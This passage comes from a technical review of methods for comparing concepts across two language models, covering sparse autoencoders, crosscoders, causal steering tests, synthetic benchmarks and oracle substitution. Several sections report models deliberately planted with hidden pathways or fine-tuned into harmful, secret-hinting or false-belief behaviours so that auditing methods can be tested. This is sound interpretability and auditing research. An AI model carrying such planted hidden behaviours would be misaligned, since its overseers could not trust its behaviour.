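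We can't tell from this study how common such labels are. A planned screen of 50 Qwen features flagged one more candidate, which the researchers rejected on inspection, and missed the disclaimer feature itself. Qwen's text was also already repetitive at the strengths needed to change its style. The labels came from the study's own answers, and labels based on a broad collection of text might have been more complete.

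The grid also gave evidence of compensation. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed any one of three features (philosophy of mind, disclaimers or wonder), Qwen's recipes and tyre-changing instructions stayed intact. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 answers to the full set of prompts filled a normal template with invented codes. Random directions that distorted the activations equally produced such answers in only 6 of 2,400 cases. Suppressing five other sets of three features, active on practical text but unrelated to introspection, produced none in 360 answers, though it caused other damage.

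A researcher who ablates one feature at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of the three matters. The evidence is weaker on Llama, where suppressing one feature did about as much damage as suppressing the whole group with equal strength, so the size of the disturbance may explain the result.

### Features that pass a filter and still carry artifacts

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) searched for features that make a model answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They used two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and eight sets of questions. Such features are easily confused with artifacts. For example, a feature that responds to the letter A will predict errors if the model tends to choose A.

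To screen for this, the researchers measured how strongly each feature's activation depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt template, the order of the answers, and the topic or length of the text. They converted each measure to a percentile among the tested features and used the highest of the four percentiles as the feature's artifact risk. A feature could proceed only if its risk was at most 0.80 in every setting that contributed evidence.

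The filters reduced 81,304 candidates, counted separately by model, layer and dictionary size, to 2,205. Nourbakhsh and colleagues kept the 300 with the best evidence of predicting errors, then selected 55 whose decoder directions seemed likely to push the model towards or away from the correct answer. All 55 had passed the artifact filter, yet 26 still had an artifact or semantic tag, because it took less to tag a feature than to filter it out. A feature was tagged if its risk was at least 0.70, if its description suggested a topic or a formatting pattern, or if it was active almost everywhere. Neither a tag nor passing the filter proves whether a feature is an artifact. The score is also relative, so a low percentile could still mean strong dependence if most features are heavily contaminated.

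The causal test used questions that were not used to select the features. Each edit set a feature to zero, set it to its average or increased it, and the researchers measured the change in the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. Editing the selected features at the tokens of the question or the answer options changed this gap by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen active features. It also corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for the random features. Both differences were statistically significant. But in 41,280 trials, the edits corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 right answers wrong.

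The direction of the effect also changed with the prompt format and the order of the answers. Across these variations, the direction was no more consistent for the selected features than for random ones. A comparison pipeline that tests each feature with a single prompt format could easily report such an effect as a stable property of the network.

A larger effect isn't necessarily better evidence. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted an earlier method, HalluSAE, and found that its features changed the score gap at the last token of the prompt by 1.76, compared with 0.15 for their own. But 95.5% of the HalluSAE features failed the artifact filter in every setting where the method used them. The HalluSAE features were also active far more often and were not detectably better at correcting answers. A pipeline that ranks candidates by effect size would have ranked the contaminated features higher.

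### Parasite features

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted change through a connection that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. One direction in activation space separates inputs by some property, while another, unrelated direction changes the output. Intervening along a combination of the two makes it look as if the property controls the output.

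In an invented example, a network's activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for a male subject and +1 for a female one, and has no effect on the verb. The second is −0.5 for every singular subject, and the network writes a plural verb when this coordinate is positive and a singular verb otherwise. "The man next to the counter" has the activation $(-1, -0.5)$ and "the woman next to the counter" has $(1, -0.5)$, so the network continues both with "is". A researcher then copies the component along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from the woman's sentence into the man's. The two activations differ by $(2, 0)$, whose component along the diagonal is $(1, 1)$, so the man's activation becomes $(0, 0.5)$ and the verb becomes "are". The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

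Sutter and colleagues created this illusion in a real model, Pythia-1b. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a transformation of the activations so that swapping one coordinate between two inputs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. The usual version allows only rotations, but they added a small linear transformation of two coordinates. With it, the subject's gender strongly affected whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb, although no competent model of English should work this way.

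The paper's other main experiment tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. Earlier work with rotations had failed to find it. With the more flexible transformation, copying the supposed variable's value from "18 + 11" into "27 + 64" could change the answer from 91 to 81, as the hypothesis predicts.

One of two available checks is to move activations to many points in the plane of the two learned coordinates and map the resulting outputs. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the line separating the inputs was perpendicular to the line separating the outputs.

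The other check is ablation. Removing the two directions from Llama left its accuracy on addition at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and about the same after removing random pairs of directions. The model therefore barely relied on the supposed carry variable, unless other components compensated for its removal. Ablation can't be used on the gender example, because the model doesn't normally perform that task. Sutter and colleagues don't claim a complete remedy, and they ask researchers to check carefully whether a pathway is parasitic.

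SAEs could have the same problem, though this is only speculation. A feature's encoder and decoder weights are separate, so they could in principle represent different concepts. Training limits this, because the decoder direction has to help reconstruct the activations on which the feature is active. The risk seems greater when a pipeline fits a flexible map between two networks and chooses the one whose interventions work best.

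### Activations outside their normal range

Interventions often create activations that the network would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this across many kinds of intervention. These activations can be harmless, but they can also switch on a hidden pathway that produces the expected result.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to measure how well researchers could detect such cases. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed later activations outside their usual range. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

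One check is to measure how far the edited activation is from normal ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", a false success was farther from normal than a genuine one with a probability of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so false successes tended to be closer to normal. A better check is to force later neurons back into their normal ranges and measure how much of the effect disappears. This separated false from genuine successes with a probability of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the probability fell to 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

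In the models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended strongly on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring only about out-of-range pathways, because the check would have missed nearly all pathways that keep neurons within their normal range. Interventions found by training were more vulnerable. When Liu and Chen trained an alignment search on a model with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways.

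### Choosing the strength

A causal test can fairly compare two matched features only if it changes both equally strongly, and there are several reasonable ways to measure strength. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two edits that used the same features of the same Llama model but computed their activations differently. The reference edit switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" on 175 of 304 inputs. When scaled to the same length, the other edit failed on 11 of those 175 and succeeded on one input where the reference edit had failed. When it was scaled to change the model's next-token probabilities by the same overall amount, the two edits had the same result on all 304 inputs.

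Matching the change in output isn't always better. On 24 inputs about gender, matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement. Matching by output also uses the results being tested, so it may hide part of a real difference.

The problem is harder with two networks because their activations have different scales. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's study, the average length of an activation vector was about 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama. A strength of 100 would therefore be a mild push in Qwen but a very large one in Llama.

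Choosing the intervention strength after seeing the results makes the test easier to pass. In the earlier example with 10,000 features and an incomplete dictionary, the causal test passed 10% of false candidates and raised precision from 9% to 45%. Suppose a researcher tries five strengths and accepts a feature that passes at any of them. If the five results were independent, $1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%$ of false candidates would pass. Even if every true candidate passed, precision would be only 20%. Results at different strengths are usually related, so the actual loss of precision would be smaller. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the strengths and the rule for passing in advance, or by applying the same search to random directions.

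### Judging the output

Many steering tests use a language model to judge whether the output expresses a concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) instructs its judge to ignore grammar, coherence and fluency. This makes sense if another measure covers those qualities, but without one, a feature that makes the model repeat "sorry" endlessly could score very well.

Simple automatic checks can also miss broken text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a standard detector for very short or looping answers. At some strengths, it flagged nothing even though the model was recycling whole phrases and the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal.

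Judges can still be accurate on a well-defined task. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a Llama judge labeled steered answers as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted, and its labels matched human labels 94% of the time. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared a judge's ratings of 1,200 texts with human ratings. Agreement was sufficient on whether a concept was present and how fluent the text was, but less satisfactory on whether the text followed the instruction. In 176 cases, the judge rated the connection to the instruction as strong where people rated it as weak.

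If the label is wrong, even a perfect judge checks for the wrong concept, so a feature with a strong and consistent effect can fail the test.

### Selecting and confirming on the same data

Suppose a pipeline steers with 1,000 candidate features on 30 prompts and reports the one with the largest effect. If none had a real effect and the measurement errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest measured effect would still average about 3.2 standard errors above zero. On new prompts, that feature's expected effect would be zero. Statisticians use the term "double dipping" for choosing a question and answering it with the same data, and *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about it to the 1940s.

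Using test data to choose features can greatly inflate a classifier's score. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) tested classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from blood data. One classifier scored 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, when the 50 most predictive measurements were chosen using all the patients, including those reserved for testing. It scored 0.711 when the measurements were chosen using only the training patients. Choosing measurements by their variance, without looking at the diagnoses, caused no such inflation.

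By analogy, choosing matches by activation similarity should bias a later causal test much less than choosing them by their effects on the output. A pipeline that selects by effect needs fresh prompts to confirm its matches. Nourbakhsh and colleagues, for example, reserved about 20% of their questions for the final test. Fresh prompts don't correct errors in the dictionary, though, because selection and confirmation both use the same faulty features.

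### Why causal tests are still worth running

A causal test is the best available filter because it adds information that isn't in the dictionary or the labels. High label scores are common even for features of random networks, but causal tests with good controls are harder to pass by chance. In the earlier study of feature ablations, no shuffled pair passed the test of matching effects. Minder and colleagues' patching test also showed that the ranking of exclusive features in their L1 crosscoder was misleading. Even an imperfect test, like the one in the 10,000-feature example, can save a human reviewer from examining thousands of false candidates.

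Causal tests still miss some errors from earlier stages. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, causal editing exposed the SAE with completely random directions but not the one with nearly random directions, perhaps because a mixture of concepts can still change the output in a useful way.

Steering also can't show whether a label correctly describes when a feature is active. A feature labelled "apologies" may produce apologies whenever a researcher turns it up, yet stay inactive on apologies in Serbian. A concept missing from both dictionaries is never tested.

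When used to check matches, a causal test can accept false matches and reject true ones. Features for apologies and for customer complaints might both make a network write "sorry", so they could pass as a match despite representing different concepts. Two features for the same concept can also have different effects in different networks, as the partial functional agreement in SharedSAE suggests, so rejecting every pair with different effects would discard some true matches.

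False exclusives are the most troublesome, because a test can repeat the dictionary's mistake. Suppose both networks represent apologies, but a crosscoder has wrongly given the apology feature a decoder of length zero in B. Steering B with that decoder adds nothing to its activations, so B's output doesn't change and the concept seems absent from B. Minder and colleagues' patching test avoided this by starting from the base model's own activations.

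## Benchmarks with known answers

To measure how often a whole pipeline is wrong, researchers need two networks and an answer key. The key has to list the concepts each network represents, mark the shared ones, and give a correct description of each. If the pipeline ends with a causal test, the key also needs each concept's effect on the output. Nobody has such a key for a real pair of language models, but several kinds of test case come with part of one:

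| Test case | Concepts in each network | Which are shared | Right labels | Effects on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activations, one network | Complete list | – | None | None |
| Synthetic activations, two networks | Complete list | Known | None | None |
| Networks with a planted behaviour | One or two | One known difference | Rough description | The planted behaviour |
| A network compared with itself | Unknown | All of them | Unknown, but should agree | Unknown, but should agree |

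### Synthetic activations for one network

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activations from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. Each activation vector is

$$x = b + \sum_i c_i\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $c_i$ is its strength, which is zero when the concept is absent. To decide which concepts are present, the program draws a set of correlated normal variables $g_i$ and switches on concept $i$ if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the concept's frequency. A concept with a frequency of 5%, for example, is present whenever $g_i$ is above 1.64. Two thirds of the concepts also form trees, like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A narrow concept can be present only if its parent is, and two siblings are never present together. About 34 concepts are present at a time.

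Because the truth is known, the benchmark can measure recovery directly:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is Song and colleagues' consistency measure with the true directions in place of the second dictionary.
- Uniqueness is the number of different concepts that the features match best, divided by the number of features.
- Precision and recall treat each feature's activation as a test for the presence of its best-matching concept. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$.

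Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 features, deliberately fewer than the number of concepts. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the activations contained the information and the SAEs did not extract all of it. Letting more features be active at once raised recall but lowered precision.

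Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the concepts poorly, so a team that chose its dictionary by reconstruction would have picked the wrong one. When the researchers represented the same concepts in fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the concepts less well.

These measures aren't designed for comparing networks, and a dictionary can score perfectly and still cause the errors that matter most in a comparison. MCC averages over matched pairs, so a dictionary that contains only 4,096 of 16,384 true directions still scores 1. If two networks represent all the same concepts and each has such a dictionary, but the dictionaries share only 3,500 concepts, a perfect matching algorithm would still wrongly report 596 concepts as exclusive to each network.

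### Using known answers to test the metrics

Researchers can also use synthetic activations to test the metrics they apply to real networks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did this for SAEBench, the standard suite of quality tests for SAEs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations and checked whether each metric ranked them by how well they recovered the true directions. A perfect dictionary, built from those directions, served as a control.

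Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) was one of two metrics that failed. It removes the features most important to a classifier for one class, such as one profession, and measures how much more this harms that classifier than the classifiers for related classes. At the usual setting of ten removed features, TPP had a rank correlation of −0.03 with MCC and −0.69 with F1.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It removes the features linked to the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. With ten features removed, SCR scores correlated with MCC at 0.65, but the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to get worse scores.

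The metrics were also unreliable on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

Sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few features, did much better. Its correlation with MCC reached 0.87 for combinations of concepts within the dictionary's range when the classifier could use 16 features. But on single concepts it was nearly useless for telling good dictionaries apart, because almost every SAE scored above 0.99 even though their true MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

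Automated label scores varied little across five runs on the same real SAE, averaging 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. This fits van der Ben and colleagues' finding that average detection scores are steady. However, Chanin couldn't check label scores against the truth, because synthetic concepts are only directions and have no correct description in words.

### Synthetic pairs of networks

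Jiralerspong and Bricken generated activations for two networks at once. Of their 2,048 concepts, 51 are exclusive to network A and 51 to network B. Network A represents concept $i$ with a direction $c_i$, while network B uses $Mc_i + t$, where $M$ is a random matrix and $t$ a random shift. Comparing directions directly is therefore useless, as it is for separately trained networks. The map distorts the space more than a rotation would, because it also stretches it. By a rough calculation, the typical cosine between two concepts rises from 0.06 in A to at least 0.09 in B.

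They used this data to test their dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides its features into three sets before training: $I_A$ for network A, $I_B$ for network B and $I_S$ for both. Leaving out the constants, the reconstructions are

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i(x)\,d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i(x)\,d_i^B$$

Crosscoder training favours shared concepts, and every type of crosscoder tested learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones. The dedicated feature sets shortened the delay, because errors in reconstructing B do not affect the features in $I_A$, the set dedicated to A.

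The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version with reserved shared features. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. The dedicated crosscoder also had a higher false positive rate in most settings.

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because a later causal test can remove them, so the value of the trade depends on that test. Suppose an ordinary crosscoder flags 40 of the 102 exclusive concepts along with 40 false candidates, and a dedicated one flags 70 along with 210 false ones. These numbers are invented, and the causal test passes 80% of true candidates:

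| | Ordinary | Dedicated |
|---|---|---|
| True findings after the test | 32 | 56 |
| Precision if the test passes 10% of false candidates | 89% | 73% |
| Precision if the test passes 50% of false candidates | 62% | 35% |

The dedicated crosscoder gives an auditor 24 more true findings, along with 17 additional false ones if the test is good or 85 if it is poor.

The size of the reserved sets also limits precision. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, each network had about 6,550 reserved features, a number that the researchers chose before training. If a network had 500 truly exclusive concepts with one feature each, at most 8% of its reserved features could represent one. Keeping only active features whose labels had a detection score of at least 0.8 still left 5,129 for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama.

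Some of these features are probably false exclusives. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as potentially important for safety, and both lists included features for hacking, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that these may be false positives, or that the two models may handle the same safety concerns through different internal mechanisms. The pattern resembles the decoupling that Minder and colleagues described, in which one shared concept becomes two exclusive features. Decoder norms can't distinguish true exclusives from false ones here, because every reserved feature is designed to have a decoder for only one network.

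The synthetic data are also easier than real networks because a shared concept is present in both networks on exactly the same inputs and with the same strength, so its activations would be perfectly correlated if the dictionaries were perfect. Real networks may represent a concept at different strengths, or only in some languages. A method could do well on this benchmark and still report such partly shared concepts as differences.

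Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, come closer to scoring several stages. They studied models that place images and text in one space. Their synthetic data have 1,024 shared concepts, another 512 found only in images and 512 found only in text. Each shared concept has one direction for images and another for text, at an angle the researchers control. They measured how well SAEs recovered the directions and, separately, how well a method aligned each concept's image and text versions.

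When the two directions were close but not identical, a single SAE trained on both kinds of input tended to merge them into one feature, which hurt recovery. Two separate SAEs, matched afterwards with the Hungarian algorithm, recovered and aligned the concepts better than SAEs trained with an extra penalty for misalignment. The result isn't evidence against crosscoders, because they have a separate decoder for each network. The recovery and alignment scores cover only shared concepts, so a one-to-one assignment could pair an image-only concept with a text-only one without lowering either score.

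### Judging exclusivity without an answer key

On real networks, Jiralerspong and Bricken replace the missing truth with an exclusivity score:

1. They train a linear map between the two networks' activations, using separate data and no crosscoder.
2. They translate a feature's direction from its own network into the other one.
3. They steer both networks with their versions of the direction on three open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", at strengths from 0 to 10.
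4. Claude rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

They sampled 500 features of each kind and kept those with good labels and a clear effect in their own network. The dedicated crosscoder's exclusive features were concentrated at the maximum score of 5. The ordinary crosscoder's most lopsided features had fewer scores of 5 and many more scores of 1, so the dedicated sets seem to contain features that are harder to transfer.

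But a failed transfer is weak evidence that a concept is missing. A random sample of Llama and Qwen features with the maximum score includes ones for hiking trails, severe winter weather, dowries and Django, a popular tool for building websites. Both models can surely write about all of these. In one published example, a Llama feature made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". The judge fairly rated the effects as completely different, but an inaccurate map or steering too strongly could also have caused this difference.

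Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that an exclusive feature has no direct linear counterpart in the other network, and they say that Llama may still understand the concept. In the terms used here, a concept can be shared even if a feature for it gets the maximum exclusivity score. A benchmark has to choose in advance whether "exclusive" means lacking a linear counterpart or lacking the concept, because the same answer could be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

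### Networks with planted behaviours

Researchers can create a known difference between real networks by fine-tuning a copy of a model to behave in a specific way. Kassem and colleagues tested their Delta-Crosscoder on ten such models. Two had learned false facts, one gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it, one had come to prefer cats after training on lists of numbers, and six had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports.

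The method trains a crosscoder with 20% of its features reserved as shared, and adds a term to the loss:

$$L_\Delta = \big\|\,(x^B - x^A) - (W^B_{\text{dec}} - W^A_{\text{dec}})\,f_\Delta(x)\,\big\|^2$$

A is the original model, B is the fine-tuned one and $f_\Delta$ contains only the activations of the features that are not shared, so the shared features can't account for the difference. To make small differences easier to find, the researchers include 100,000 answers written by each model in the training data and run every answer through both models.

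For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three features with the most lopsided decoder norms. They counted the model as a success if at least one feature passed a check that combined steering with a look at the text that activated it most. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, compared with six for a crosscoder with reserved shared features and four for BatchTopK crosscoders. (The paper's description of one BatchTopK version names five successes.)

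Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for their method and 40% to 60% for the others. They define a false positive as a model for which the method finds no valid feature, which is normally called a miss. The 0% therefore means perfect recall of the planted behaviours, but doesn't measure how many reported features are wrong. They also report that in most settings only the highest-ranked of the three features caused the behaviour. In those settings, two of the three are false positives by the usual definition.

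Even the usual definition is hard to apply, because fine-tuning can change more than the researchers intended. In the harmful models, one recovered feature controlled the harmful behaviour and another controlled refusals, which nobody had meant to change. A benchmark that listed only the bad advice would have counted the refusal feature as an error, even though it was a real difference. Planted behaviours can therefore measure recall much better than precision.

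They also provide a known difference in behaviour, though models that behave differently don't always represent different concepts. When Kassem and colleagues steered the original model with the harmful feature, it became harmful too. The original model could apparently already represent what the feature stands for, and fine-tuning changed when the feature was active.

Kassem and colleagues used a fairly flexible standard for success. In the model with a preference for cats, steering with the feature had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the original model it promoted animals in general. They still counted this case as a success because the feature responded to cats and to number sequences like those in the training data.

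In a stricter part of the study, a blind grader, itself a language model, saw five activating texts and two steered answers and had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. This is close to an end-to-end test because it scores what a reader could conclude from the pipeline's output. The grader did about as well as an agent that could question the fine-tuned model, except on the cat preference, where the agent did better.

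### Controls that need no answer key

Anyone who compares two networks can also run the pipeline on pairs for which the answer is obvious.

| Comparison | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A network with itself, using retrained dictionaries | Everything is shared | Unstable features or missed matches |
| A network with a rotated copy | Everything is shared | Dependence on the choice of axes |
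| A trained network with a random one | Only properties of the text itself are shared | Matches that need no learning |

A self-comparison is demanding when the method uses separate dictionaries, as Paulo and Belrose's 30% overlap showed, but it can be almost trivial with a joint dictionary. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama, the two decoders had to reconstruct the same activations from the same features, so training would tend to make them alike. A harder test would be to fine-tune one copy briefly on ordinary text, which changes the weights but adds no particular behaviour.

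Self-comparison can also correct an estimate of how much two networks share. Suppose matching finds matches for 30% of a network's features in a retrained dictionary for the same network, and for 24% in a dictionary for another network. If matching works equally well in both cases and makes few false matches, the networks share about $0.24 / 0.30 = 80\%$ of the concepts, not the raw 24%. Matching is probably harder between different networks, which would make the true overlap even higher.

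For a rotated copy, the researcher multiplies every activation vector by a random rotation $Q$ before training the second dictionary, and undoes the rotation when steering. Matching by decoder direction should then fail completely. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given direction. Much higher cosines must come from something other than the network's concepts, such as a shared random initialization. Matching by activations should work about as well as in an ordinary self-comparison.

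A rotated copy would also test the exclusivity score well. A linear map can reverse the rotation exactly, so every feature should transfer and get a score of 1. Any higher score would come from noise in the steering or the judge. Two copies of a model trained from different seeds would also test the linear map, though their concepts may not be identical. Published feature comparisons don't seem to include a rotated copy of a real network. The random map in Jiralerspong and Bricken's synthetic data is the closest equivalent.

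They also ran a useful control of the opposite kind, on behaviours that both networks should share. They took directions that another method had found in Llama for evil, made-up and flattering answers, and translated each into Qwen using the ten most similar shared features. Steering Qwen with the translated directions had much the same effects as in Llama. These three successes are encouraging, but an average over ten features could work even if a few of them were false matches.

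### An end-to-end benchmark

No public benchmark seems to score extraction, labels, matches and causal tests together. For labels on real networks, Kim and colleagues' tool separates failures by stage and checks for arbitrarily split concepts before it judges any explanation. But it has no known correct labels to compare against, so it relies on agreement among several explainers and scoring methods, which could all make the same mistake.

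The main obstacle is that synthetic concepts have no names. One solution is to generate the activations from real text. The designers would write definitions for a few thousand concepts, such as "a year in the twentieth century", "an apology" or "a line of code that imports a library", and tag every occurrence of each one in a large collection of text. A program would then build each network's activations from the tags, giving each concept a different direction in each network. An explainer could read the text snippets as usual, and the written definition would be the correct label.

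Programs can tag simple concepts exactly, but a language model would have to tag the others. Its mistakes wouldn't affect the scores for extraction or matching, because the tags determine the activations. They would make a definition slightly wrong, though, so people should check a sample of the tags.

The data should also include the cases that cause trouble in real comparisons:

- Some shared concepts should be weaker in one network, or present there only in English text, and the key should list them as partly shared.
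- Concepts should form hierarchies and vary widely in frequency, as in SynthSAEBench.
- The share of exclusive concepts should range from zero to perhaps half, since precision depends so heavily on it.
- Each concept should raise the probability of certain words by a known amount. A few should have no effect, and others should have a backup that takes over when a researcher removes them.

The benchmark would then score each stage and allow researchers to replace its output with the right answer, which is how the next section traces errors to their source:

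| Stage | Score | Right answer to substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Share of concepts recovered in each network, and share of features that match none | True directions and activations |
| Labelling | How often a judge can pick the right definition from a list of closely related ones | Written definitions |
| Matching | Precision and recall of pairs, among features that recovered a concept | True pairs |
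| Causal test | Pass rates for true and false claims | True effects |

The end-to-end score would apply to the final report. A claim such as "only A represents apologies" is correct only if A represents the concept, B doesn't, and the label is right. Suppose there are 102 exclusive concepts and the pipeline reports 200 differences. If 70 of those claims are correct and together cover 60 distinct concepts, precision is 35% and recall is 59%. Claims of sameness need separate scores, because a fault can make one list mostly wrong while barely affecting the other.

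Before anyone uses such a benchmark, its designers should run it with the right answer substituted at every stage and check that the score is perfect. This is worth checking because SCR ranked a perfect dictionary low. The designers should also run a pipeline with a random dictionary, which should score close to zero.

Finally, they should measure how much scores vary between runs. Chanin estimates the standard deviation $s$ of a score from five runs and treats a difference between two single runs as reliable only if it exceeds about $3.93\,s$. If precision has a standard deviation of two percentage points, single runs of two pipelines would have to differ by about eight points for the difference to be reliable.

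### Whether synthetic data assume the answer

Synthetic activations are designed as sums of a few fixed directions. SAEs are based on the theory that activations in real networks also have this structure, so a good score on synthetic data can't be evidence for the theory. Some concepts in real networks may not be single directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a minimum standard. An SAE that fails when the theory is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real network. None of the SAEs they tested recovered the concepts perfectly, so the failures can't all be due to the theory being wrong. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, but it also means that passing the benchmark is little evidence that an SAE will work on a real network.

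It also assumes that the synthetic data are no harder than real activations, which isn't certain. Choi and colleagues showed that recovery can collapse when only the number of concepts changes. A real network might also arrange related concepts in a way that helps an SAE, whereas random directions don't help. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their level of overlap matches what a billion concepts would produce in a model of Gemma-2-2B's size, but they acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of concepts or how strongly they should be correlated.

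They also point out that their benchmark reproduces several results from real language models, including that Matryoshka SAEs predict concepts well despite their poor reconstruction. This is some evidence that the data are realistic, although the designers included hierarchy partly because earlier work had shown that SAEs struggle with it. Still, the ranking of SAE types stayed broadly the same when they varied the correlations, frequencies and depth of the hierarchy.

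Other conclusions are less stable. In the audit of metrics, the correlation between SCR and true recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the synthetic data, though each variation was run only once. A pipeline's error rate on a single synthetic dataset shouldn't be quoted as its error rate on real networks, which could be much higher or lower. A ranking of two pipelines is more likely to carry over if it holds across many variations, including some in which concepts are not single directions. Planted behaviours can provide a partial check, since their activations come from real networks and don't depend on a theory of how concepts are stored.

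## Tracing a failure to the stage that caused it

In the example with 10,000 features, 36% of the reported differences were real and correctly labelled. B's dictionary contained 60% of the shared concepts, and 80% of the labels were correct. A pipeline with a complete dictionary would get the same 36% if only 46% of its labels were correct. We can't tell from the final score that the first pipeline needs a better dictionary and the second needs better labels.

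Researchers have two ways to find the faulty stage. In oracle substitution, they replace one stage's output with the correct one and rerun the rest of the pipeline. In staged diagnosis, people examine individual failures and rule out one possible cause at a time.

### Oracle substitution

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to a system that writes captions for images. People simulated fixes to its components, and the researchers measured how much each fix would improve the whole system.

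The measurement compares two runs on the same items. Let $S_{\text{pred}}$ be the final score when the later stages receive the earlier stages' predictions, and $S_{\text{true}}$ the score when they receive the right answers instead. The gap is

$$\Delta = S_{\text{true}} - S_{\text{pred}}$$

If a perfect score is 1, then $1 - S_{\text{true}}$ is the failure that better input wouldn't fix. Suppose a stage's outputs are either right or wrong, and a share $e$ of its inputs is wrong. Let $b$ be its error rate on those inputs, and $a'$ its error rate on the same inputs after someone corrects them. Then the gap is $\Delta = e\,(b - a')$, which is large only if upstream errors are frequent and greatly raise the stage's error rate.

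The table below shows this for the 10,000-feature example, with one stage replaced at a time. For precision and recall, a reported difference counts as correct only if it is real and correctly labelled.

| Stage replaced by the right answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 58% |
| Extraction (B's dictionary is complete) | 63% | 58% |
| Matching | 41% | 64% |
| Causal test | 80% | 72% |
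| Labelling | 45% | 72% |

Replacing the causal test with a perfect one raises precision the most, but the original test may not have caused most of the errors. A perfect test removes every false candidate, including the thousands that exist only because B's dictionary is incomplete. The gap for a late stage measures how much a perfect version would help, which can be much more than the harm the actual stage does.

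The gains also overlap, since they add up to 85 percentage points and precision can only rise by 64. Replacing the stages cumulatively gives gains that add up to 64, but the gain from each stage depends on the order. In pipeline order, replacing extraction raises precision by 27 points, matching by 17, the causal test by 0 and labelling by 20. In reverse order, labelling adds 9 points, the causal test adds 55, and matching and extraction add nothing. Pipeline order is better for finding which stage caused the errors, because each stage already has correct input when it is replaced, so its gain reflects only its own errors.

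Researchers also have to decide what counts as the right answer for a middle stage. In the table, perfect matching finds every pair that B's dictionary allows, but still flags the concepts missing from that dictionary. If the researchers had instead supplied the true list of shared concepts, precision would have been 80% rather than 41%, and they would have attributed to matching a gain that came from repairing extraction.

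### Two pipelines from other fields

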